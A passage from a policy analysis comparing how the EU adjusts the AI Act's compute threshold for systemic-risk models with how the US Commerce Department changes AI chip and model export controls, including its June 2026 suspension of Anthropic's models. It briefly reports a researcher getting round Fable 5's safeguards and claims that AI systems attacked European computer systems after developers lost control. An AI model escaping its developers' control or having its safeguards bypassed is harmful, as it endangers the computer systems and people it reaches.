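The threshold appears to have remained at 10^25 FLOP in early December 2026, with no public sign of a draft delegated act. Uuk's list of topics discussed at the AI Board's 18 November meeting includes recent technological developments, support for small companies, testing rules for autonomous vehicles and national experience with enforcement, but not the threshold. The Board's next meeting is due in early March 2027.

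Recognition time, counted from July 2025, has now reached 16 months, more than twice the length of the whole fast procedure. It did not end with the February 2026 priority list, because the Commission had decided only to examine the threshold.

### Why nobody can force a decision

According to LexisNexis, the Commission may choose when to adopt a delegated act if the law sets no date. EU lawmakers sometimes do set one. The Digital Omnibus added Article 2(13) to the AI Act, which lets the Commission limit duties on some high-risk AI systems where other EU product laws already give equal protection. The Commission must adopt the delegated acts for this by 2 August 2027.

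A fixed deadline makes it easier for others to enforce a duty to act. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by missing a 2013 deadline for a delegated act on hormone-disrupting chemicals. Sweden, which brought the case, could easily prove the breach because the date was fixed. A government that sued over the AI threshold would first have to show that a change had become "necessary", and the Commission could answer that it was still studying the matter.

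### The case for waiting

Companies value a threshold that stays fixed while they plan a training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the threshold will probably matter more than the word "presumption" suggests. The Act leaves open whether every general-purpose model needs tests for systemic risk, and the compute figure gives developers a definite cutoff. The industry position paper also favors compute for its legal certainty. It points out that models often score so high on benchmarks that the tests no longer separate good models from better ones, that new benchmarks keep replacing old ones, and that there are no agreed standards for running them.

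But a threshold of 10^26 would be as definite as one of 10^25, and the same industry paper proposes the higher number. Legal certainty is a reason to change the threshold rarely and to announce changes well in advance. The fast procedure takes more than six months, so companies would have some warning anyway.

Public evidence about which models are above the threshold is also weak, but the Commission should soon know much more. Providers have had to notify it of models above the threshold since August 2025, and the AI Office can now demand information from them. With another year of notifications and answers, the Commission could base a new threshold on companies' own figures. Still, this evidence would be most useful if a review were already under way, and collecting it is part of the procedure's first step.

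The most serious objection to raising the threshold is that the Commission could miss dangerous models. More than 20 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have estimated training compute between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would mean that none of these were presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Any that did have them would still belong in the systemic-risk category, but someone would have to show this for each model, and companies would have less reason to look. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could even place ESM3, a protein-design model, in the category by an individual decision, although its developer used only 10^24 FLOP to train it.

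The incidents of 2026 have strengthened this objection. The open letter that asks the EU to verify reported compute also urges full enforcement of the AI Act, and Uuk names two members of the European Parliament and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, among its supporters. The letter argues that the latest models have dangerous cyberattack abilities, and that AI systems attacked European computer systems after their developers lost control of them. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents occurred and how the companies changed their safety practices afterwards. Releasing a large group of models from the presumption during these inquiries would be hard to defend politically, even if none of those models had been involved in the incidents.

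### The case for acting

The category of models covered by the threshold no longer matches its purpose. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains the compute condition as a test for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP meets that condition with about a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If it matches the most advanced models, the reason is better training methods, which the threshold does not measure. If it does not, the threshold covers a model that lawmakers did not have in mind.

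Covering too many models also takes up the regulator's time. For each additional model, the AI Office has to read a notification, a risk assessment and possibly incident reports while it investigates the companies at the frontier. Epoch AI's count of 33 is already well above the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues think an authority should examine closely, though some of the 33 may not be on sale in the EU.

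Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" update the threshold when necessary, although its own questions and answers use "may". The Commission can judge whether a change is necessary, but once it concludes that the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, it must amend it. It can lawfully leave the threshold alone only by putting off that conclusion, which may help explain why the review has been so slow to reach one.

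Waiting looks better if the alternative is only to raise the threshold. A delegated act that also added a capability test would address much of the worry about lost oversight, provided that the AI Office actually tests models below the threshold. However, in its 2026 priorities, the Commission kept the review of the threshold and set aside the criteria for systemic risk. That could lead to a higher threshold without better criteria, which is the outcome that people worried about oversight have most reason to fear.

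The argument for starting now is strong even if the right number is uncertain. The Commission can change the number or abandon the act at any time before adoption, so it loses little by opening the procedure. If it decided on 4 January 2027 to prepare an act, the new threshold would bind in late July 2027 in the fast case and in December 2028 in the slow case, five years after negotiators agreed on 10^25.

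## Changing the EU rule's reach without changing the number

The EU can change which models carry the AI Act's systemic-risk duties without changing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can add a model below the threshold, exempt one above it if the provider makes a good enough case, and reinterpret the Act through guidelines. The AI Office can have the Code of Practice rewritten, which changes what the duties involve. Parliament and the Council can amend the Act itself if the Commission proposes it. The table lists these tools roughly from fastest to slowest.

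| Tool | Who can start it | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designating a model below the threshold | Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel | No set period |
| Contesting the presumption above the threshold | The model's provider | No deadline for the Commission's decision |
| Guidelines | Commission | 87 days in 2025, from consultation to publication |
| Revising the Code of Practice | AI Office | Nine months for the first version |
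| Amending the Act | Commission proposes; Parliament and Council decide | 250 days for the Digital Omnibus |

The last three figures each come from a single case. The Code took slightly longer to write than the Omnibus took to pass, but its drafters had no earlier version to work from, and legislators passed the Omnibus under an unusual deadline.

### Adding a smaller model

Under the law as of 27 July 2026, shown on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. Either way, the Commission compares the model's capabilities or impact with those of the most advanced models, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months the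 provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, and it can ask again six months after each refusal.

The Act addresses the spread of capabilities to models trained with less compute by letting the Commission designate individual models. For example, if a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP turns out to be able to break into computer networks, the Commission can apply the systemic-risk rules to it without affecting any other model.

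But the Commission has to find the model first. According to its FAQ, it does not expect providers to notify it of models below 10^25 FLOP. It could designate models from August 2025, but for the first year it could not make a company hand over information or open a model to testing. It now has both powers. The Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes new channels for whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models to report violations.

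Designation also applies only to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3, the protein-design model that some researchers want the Commission to designate, meets the compute criterion but probably not the criterion for what it can generate. The Commission allows exceptions for models that can competently do a wide range of tasks, so supporters of designation would have to show that ESM3 can do this.

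### Releasing a larger model

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will exceed the threshold, and it may learn this before training starts. With the notification, it may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, supported by benchmark results, or by forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The provider cannot rely on safeguards, so if a model could help with a cyberattack but has been trained to refuse, the Commission still considers the risk present.

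The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision.

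The Commission's reading of "most advanced" strengthens this tool. The Commission does not tie high-impact capabilities to a fixed level, and it expects the level to rise as models improve. It also considers how far a model's training compute exceeds the threshold. A model slightly above 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a reasonable chance of release from the rule. If enough providers obtained release, the threshold would rise in practice while the legal number stayed the same.

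On Kumar and Manning's forecast, exempting every model more than a factor of ten behind the largest would take more than 20 decisions a year, each based largely on evidence the company had selected. The word "exceptionally" also suggests that lawmakers did not expect exemptions to become routine, and the Commission asks for arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model or accepted a rebuttal. Its press release on enforcement and its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* don't mention any such decisions. That is only weak evidence that there were none, because the Commission could have made them without announcing them there. The scientific panel is unlikely to have issued an alert before mid-2026, since it held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began. Its second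 regular meeting was on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. If the list were complete, a small model on it would suggest a designation, and a large model missing from it would suggest a successful rebuttal or a failure to notify.

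### Reinterpreting the Act through guidelines

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, 15 days before the duties for general-purpose models began. It did not need consent from Parliament or the Council. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Commission's consultation draft proposed 10^22 FLOP as the level for general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The Commission raised this to 10^23 in the final text, having decided that its examples of models below that level, which came from universities and research nonprofits, did not represent the models the Act should cover. It could make this tenfold change in less than three months because it had set the number itself. It cannot use guidelines to change the 10^25 threshold, which is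 in the Act.

Guidelines can still change which models reach 10^25 FLOP, because they define what counts as training compute. A provider must include the compute it used to generate private training data, even for samples it discarded. It may leave out compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, test models, or train a "teacher" model for distillation. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^24 to generate texts to train on. If it keeps the texts private, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. On a literal reading, publishing the texts would put the model below the threshold.

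Providers are also allowed a 30% margin of error, so one that reports 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations in good faith may have used almost 1.2 × 10^25.

The Commission normally treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. It expects few modifications to qualify at present.

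The one-third test misses some important changes. Erben and colleagues describe a small model that improved greatly at mathematics after extra training that used only about 2% of the original compute. The test also leaves a gap just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds the threshold, but the addition is only 22% of the original, so neither company would normally have to notify the Commission. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the second company as the provider if the model had changed significantly.

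The European Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from one large pretraining run as a single model. Later training therefore counts towards the model's total training compute, and a model can cross the threshold after release. But this reading can also delay the duties for new versions of older models. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission acknowledges that a version released now may still benefit from this delay. A company that keeps improving an old base model could sell far more capable versions of it before that deadline.

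Outsiders may be unable to tell which releases are new models. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the Irish research group AIAL reviewed the training-data summaries that providers must publish. It found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built Sol from Luna, OpenAI may not have to publish a separate summary for Sol.

The Commission has promised to review the guidelines "as soon as it becomes necessary", without naming a date. A July 2026 bulletin by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the guidelines' date as 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake for 2025 and not a sign of a new version.

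### Revising the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice describes how companies can meet their duties, so revising it cannot move a model into or out of the systemic-risk category. A revision could still make the duties lighter for models far behind the frontier or add measures against a new danger. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* said in a statement published with it in July 2025 that they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They based this range on the Act's focus on the most advanced models, and warned that the threshold might soon cover many other providers. Besides updating the number, they suggested a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption, thresholds that use something other than compute,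 and a public commitment to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

The chairs' assumption may still hold, because they counted providers and Epoch AI counted models. Several of Epoch AI's 33 models are from OpenAI. The Code also calls for scrutiny in proportion to a model's risk and for simpler compliance by small firms, so a provider the chairs did not have in mind does not have to do everything a leading developer does.

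The chairs asked the Commission to announce, when it published the Code, how the chapter would be updated. They wanted regular reviews, such as every two years, that would involve independent experts but not repeat the full nine months of drafting. They would also have allowed emergency updates with immediate effect in "very rare and exceptional cases". A two-year cycle would put the first review in mid-2027.

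Article 56(8), in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended AI Act, requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of codes of practice "as appropriate", particularly when new technical standards emerge. Article 56 sets no review interval and provides no emergency procedure.

The chairs also wanted the AI Office to publish guidance between reviews, and the Commission has published some. In October 2026 it released *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on the Code's rules about who inside a company answers for systemic risk. The report recommends what providers should do first and includes a checklist. Guidance like this can clarify the Code's existing commitments, but adding a new one requires revising the Code.

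Some changes don't require revising the rules, because the Code makes companies update their own documents. Signatories promise to keep their safety frameworks at least "state-of-the-art" and to record each change and the reason for it. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached. Safety practice can therefore advance between reviews, provided the AI Office checks the updates.

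The chairs doubted that the AI Office had enough people to follow developments at the frontier. They wrote that its staff were excellent but constantly faced urgent deadlines, so scanning the frontier was "nobody's job". This gap would lengthen recognition time for every tool that the Commission must initiate. The chairs recommended a dedicated foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 people. The AI Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. He and the scientific panel could fill part of the gap, but they are not the full-time unit that the chairs described.

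### Amending the Act: the Digital Omnibus

An amendment can change any part of the Act. Lawmakers could replace training compute with another measure, exempt old models, or set a date by which the Commission must review the threshold. Only an amendment can make such a date binding on the Commission.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, is so far the only amendment of this kind to change the Act's main duties. Its dates come from the European Parliament resolution that adopted it, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

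| Date | Step | Days since proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Omnibus | 0 |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its amendments | 127 |
| 13 May 2026 | Council promises to approve the text agreed with Parliament | 175 |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts the agreed text | 209 |
| 8 July 2026 | Official date of the regulation | 231 |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication in the Official Journal | 247 |
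| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force | 250 |

Lawmakers were hurrying to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. Parliament and the Council agreed at first reading, and the Omnibus took effect six days before that date, but only because they chose a short wait after publication. Under the EU's default of 20 days, it would have taken effect on 13 August.

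Some of the results look like hurried compromises. The Commission and the Council wanted a six-month grace period for providers that must mark AI-generated content, Parliament wanted three months, and they settled on four. On the main issue, however, Parliament and the Council rejected the Commission's proposal to start the high-risk duties after it confirmed that standards and support were available. They chose fixed dates instead, 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, so that companies would know when the duties begin.

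Despite the rush, Parliament and the Council added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which the Commission had not proposed. They could also have changed the systemic-risk threshold, but they left it alone, as the Commission had preferred. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows no changes to Article 51 or Article 52, so the 10^25 FLOP threshold and the procedures for designation and rebuttal remain the same.

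An amendment to the systemic-risk rules alone would have no such deadline. The duties already apply, so the existing threshold would stay in force during negotiations, and a government that preferred that threshold would have little reason to hurry.

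## How a US export control is changed, and who decides

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change a US export control on the day it publishes the new text, and the Commerce Secretary can impose a control on one company by letter, without publishing anything. By comparison, EU lawmakers took 250 days to amend the AI Act, even though they were trying to move quickly.

These powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which President Trump signed that August as part of the annual defence act. ECRA lets the Commerce Department list controlled items and require licences to export them. It covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations, so most changes to US export controls are amendments to those regulations.

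Under the Administrative Procedure Act, most US agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and usually wait 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. ECRA exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from these requirements, as BIS noted in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on chip sales to China. One reason is that advance notice would let foreign buyers stock up before a restriction began.

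ECRA also exempts BIS from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act under which courts review agency decisions. Someone who sues over an export control therefore generally has to show that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution, not just that they reasoned poorly.

### From trigger to effective date

Under ECRA, the Commerce Secretary must consult the State, Defense and Energy departments when setting controls. Typically, Commerce officials draft a rule, the other three departments comment, and the White House budget office reviews it if it counts as "significant". BIS then sends the text to the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. ECRA does not require BIS to show the public a draft.

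BIS's most recent chip rule departed from this outline. Chinese companies need a licence to buy advanced US chips, but some data centres outside China were renting computing power to these companies. In August 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that a small group within the administration was working on a rule to stop this. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the resulting rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former CEO of Nvidia.

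BIS released the text on 15 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day the *Federal Register* published it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Data centres that were already selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security was unusually clear about who decided. It described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) does not name either body among those the Commerce Secretary must consult.

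*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also makes later changes easier. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. The text does not mention Defense or Energy.

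### Instruments ranked by speed

BIS can also change what exporters must do without amending the regulations. The table lists its main instruments, fastest first.

| Instrument | Example | When it took effect | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter to one company | Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | On receipt | Other companies cannot see the standard |
| Promise not to enforce | AI Diffusion Rule, 13 May 2025 | Same day | The rule remains law |
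| Published guidance | Huawei's Ascend chips, 13 May 2025 | Same day, as a reading of existing law | New duties without a new rule |
| Final rule | Chip sales to China, 15 January 2026 | On publication | No public comment |
| Interim final rule | Remote access, 19 November 2026 | On publication | Binds before anyone can comment |

An "is-informed" letter tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Commerce does not publish the letters, which often precede public restrictions. A company that receives one may therefore lose sales to a competitor that has not.

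Guidance can go beyond its purpose of explaining existing rules. In May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS warned that using certain Huawei chips risked breaking US export law. The agency also warned foreign companies against training AI models for Chinese firms if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS might put such a company on its Entity List, a list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods, even if the company had not broken any export rule.

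BIS can issue final and interim final rules about equally fast, because it doesn't need comments before either. In the January 2026 final rule, BIS moved applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change took effect the same day, and BIS did not ask for comments. An interim final rule at least lets companies point out mistakes in comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, suggests that companies comment on how BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres. They have to comply with its method in the meantime.

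### Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule on 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration ended. The rule divided the world into three tiers. Advanced chips could be exported to the first tier without a licence, while applicants could expect approval for exports to the second tier and refusal for the third, which included China. The rule also controlled the export of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some models trained with more than a set, adjustable amount of compute. Companies had until 15 May to comply with the full rule.

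Chip companies objected, as did US allies and partners. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and replace it "in the future". Officials were not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

But BIS left the rule in the regulations, and it was still there in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Because the rule had also restated some of BIS's earlier guidance, companies could not tell whether those parts still applied. In May 2026 BIS had to remind exporters that the older controls remained in force, including the licence requirement for chips sold to companies based in China.

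A promise not to enforce a rule is also weak protection for exporters, because officials can change their minds. BIS later stated that it had never enforced the rule, but a company that exported without the required licence in 2025 could not have been certain that BIS wouldn't enforce it.

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several ways the administration could replace the rule, including targeted controls on Southeast Asia and other places where smuggling was common, and a stricter worldwide licence requirement without tiers. The November 2026 rule is closest to the targeted controls. It also shares one of the Diffusion Rule's aims, limiting China's access to computing power in offshore data centres.

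Only a few provisions of the AI Diffusion Rule are still in force. On 19 November 2026, BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, most of the exceptions to it and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster names two parts that BIS kept. One is an exception that lets companies ship chips abroad for manufacturing and storage. The other extends US controls to advanced chips made anywhere with US technology, whatever their destination.

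BIS formally repealed the rule 555 days after announcing that it would. The repeal did not need a proposal or a comment period, so procedure does not explain the delay. BIS had planned to finish by the end of September 2026. Miller & Chevalier cite staff turnover and a long government shutdown as reasons for the agency's slow work in this period.

### Withdrawing Anthropic's models

Anthropic launched two models on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 was very good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic intended it for government agencies and selected companies. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses.

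At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

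The two legal grounds in the letter were an ECRA provision on interim controls for emerging technologies and a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared such users could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

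A tip from Amazon reportedly prompted the decision. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, told the government. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm this when a House committee questioned him in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

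Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that this had turned up only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company also said it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but Cyber Security News (2026) reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

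Commerce then eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. In return, Anthropic promised to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing the models, according to the letter as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirement again. On 30 June Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

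Measured from the launch, recognition time was three days and procedure time was zero. No other revision described so far was nearly as fast.

#### Was the letter lawful?

Commerce relied on a new reading of its powers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud without receiving the underlying technology was not an export. The military-intelligence regulation covers particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, including those from close allies.

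Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, one of the few arguments the statute leaves open. Commerce's decision to lift the restrictions may have removed the reason for the suit before a court could rule on that argument.

#### Licensing without a published standard

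Critics say the government now licenses frontier models without publishing the standard they must meet. Ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order on a "voluntary framework" under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order expressly avoids creating a licence requirement. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

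Kessler's own testimony supports the critics. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's procedure. By then, OpenAI had agreed to the government's request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners.

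Developers also could not look up what the government expected of them. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In November, BIS deleted the only published control on model weights, which had at least stated a threshold. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that the approval system was "opaque, almost vibes-based".

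The critics are right about the missing standard. Their argument that Commerce should not have such a power at all is weaker, because attackers can start using a dangerous model within hours of its release, while an interim final rule takes at least several days even after officials have written it. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

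Commerce could have used the letter as a stopgap and then published a rule. Mayer Brown suggests, for example, that BIS could use 0Y521, its temporary category for newly controlled items, to list the technical features that make a model a concern. This would have given every developer the same threshold and let outside experts check whether Fable 5 was above it.

### Who asks for changes

The White House has the most influence, and it does not always act for security reasons. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by parties on its restricted lists. Less than two months later, it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" because of trade negotiations with China, according to Miller & Chevalier.

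Companies can get rules clarified as well as loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) the day after the AI Diffusion Rule, in response to public requests. Chip manufacturers wanted to know which customer checks would satisfy BIS, and the rule set up lists of approved chip designers. It gave the companies more certainty but also new reporting duties.

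Allies usually have to object after a decision is made. Their protests helped end the AI Diffusion Rule, and the European Commission warned that controls on Anthropic's models "should not be discriminatory". Some governments do better by negotiating. In July 2026, for example, BIS eased its treatment of exports to the United Arab Emirates.

Congress has had little success with letters and hearings. In October 2025 four committee chairmen asked BIS to act on high-risk sectors such as chip-making equipment and undersea cables. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, was still asking why it had not. On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) questioned the basis for the action against Anthropic. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to companies were replacing rules that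 apply equally to everyone.

### Bills on BIS's powers

Congress can limit the executive's discretion by law. In 1997, it required the executive to report before relaxing computer controls. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would similarly give congressional committees 30 days to review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, with a chance to block them. The bill would limit BIS only when BIS loosened controls, so it would not have affected the letter to Anthropic.

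The Remote Access Security Act, still pending at the end of June 2026, would give BIS the power to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now, reasoning that Congress would not otherwise need to grant it.

BIS avoided much of this problem in its November rule by controlling the chips. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. If a data centre takes on such customers later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a separate licence. The bill would matter more for access to AI models, because the chips that run them are often in the United States and nobody exports anything physical.

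Neither bill would require BIS to publish the standard behind an is-informed letter or set an expiration date for one. The letter to Anthropic would have stayed in force until BIS sent another.

### Does speed bring reversals?

BIS or Commerce has reversed three major measures since January 2025, each within four months.

| Measure | Issued | Reversed | Days | Reported reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
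| AI Diffusion Rule | 15 January 2025 | 13 May 2025 (repeal announced) | 118 | New administration; protests from industry and allies |
| Affiliates Rule | 30 September 2025 | 10 November 2025 (suspended) | 41 | Trade talks with China |
| Licence requirement for Anthropic's models | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 (lifted) | 18 | Talks with Anthropic and a security review |

Lack of consultation probably contributed to the reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, because BIS heard the strongest objections after it had already set a compliance date. An ordinary proposal and comment period would have brought them out earlier, although the Biden administration might have left office before finishing the rule. A comment period would not have saved the Affiliates Rule, which the government suspended as part of a bargain with China. In that case the ability to act quickly was useful, because negotiators could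 offer a suspension and deliver it within weeks.

These are the most noticeable cases, but rules made quickly can also last. The January 2025 rule on customer checks took effect immediately, stayed in force after the change of administration and became stricter in November 2026. Slow procedures also don't prevent reversals. The EU spent more than three years on the AI Act, then postponed some of its main duties shortly before they were due to take effect.

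Speed makes reversals easier and leaves officials more mistakes to correct, but most of the pressure to reverse comes from politics. The EU's postponement was easier to follow because lawmakers passed a public amendment with new fixed dates, while exporters had to work for 18 months with a US rule that was still in the regulations but that officials had promised not to enforce.

The Affiliates Rule has left them with similar uncertainty. Its suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but on that day the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027.

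## Adjusting the US chip thresholds, 2022 to 2026

BIS has revised its limits on AI chips several times since October 2022, and Nvidia, the largest maker of such chips, has repeatedly designed chips for China that fall just under them. Much of the argument over each revision has been about whether BIS should measure a chip's speed, its links to other chips, its size or its memory.

### How BIS measures a chip

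AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add a third, a step called a multiply-accumulate operation. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that introduced the name total processing performance (TPP), gives this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can theoretically do per second at peak. The formula doubles MacTOPS because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. TPP is therefore the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

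Performance density relates TPP to the chip's size:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. BIS counts only logic dies with three-dimensional ("non-planar") transistors, which all recent advanced chips use.

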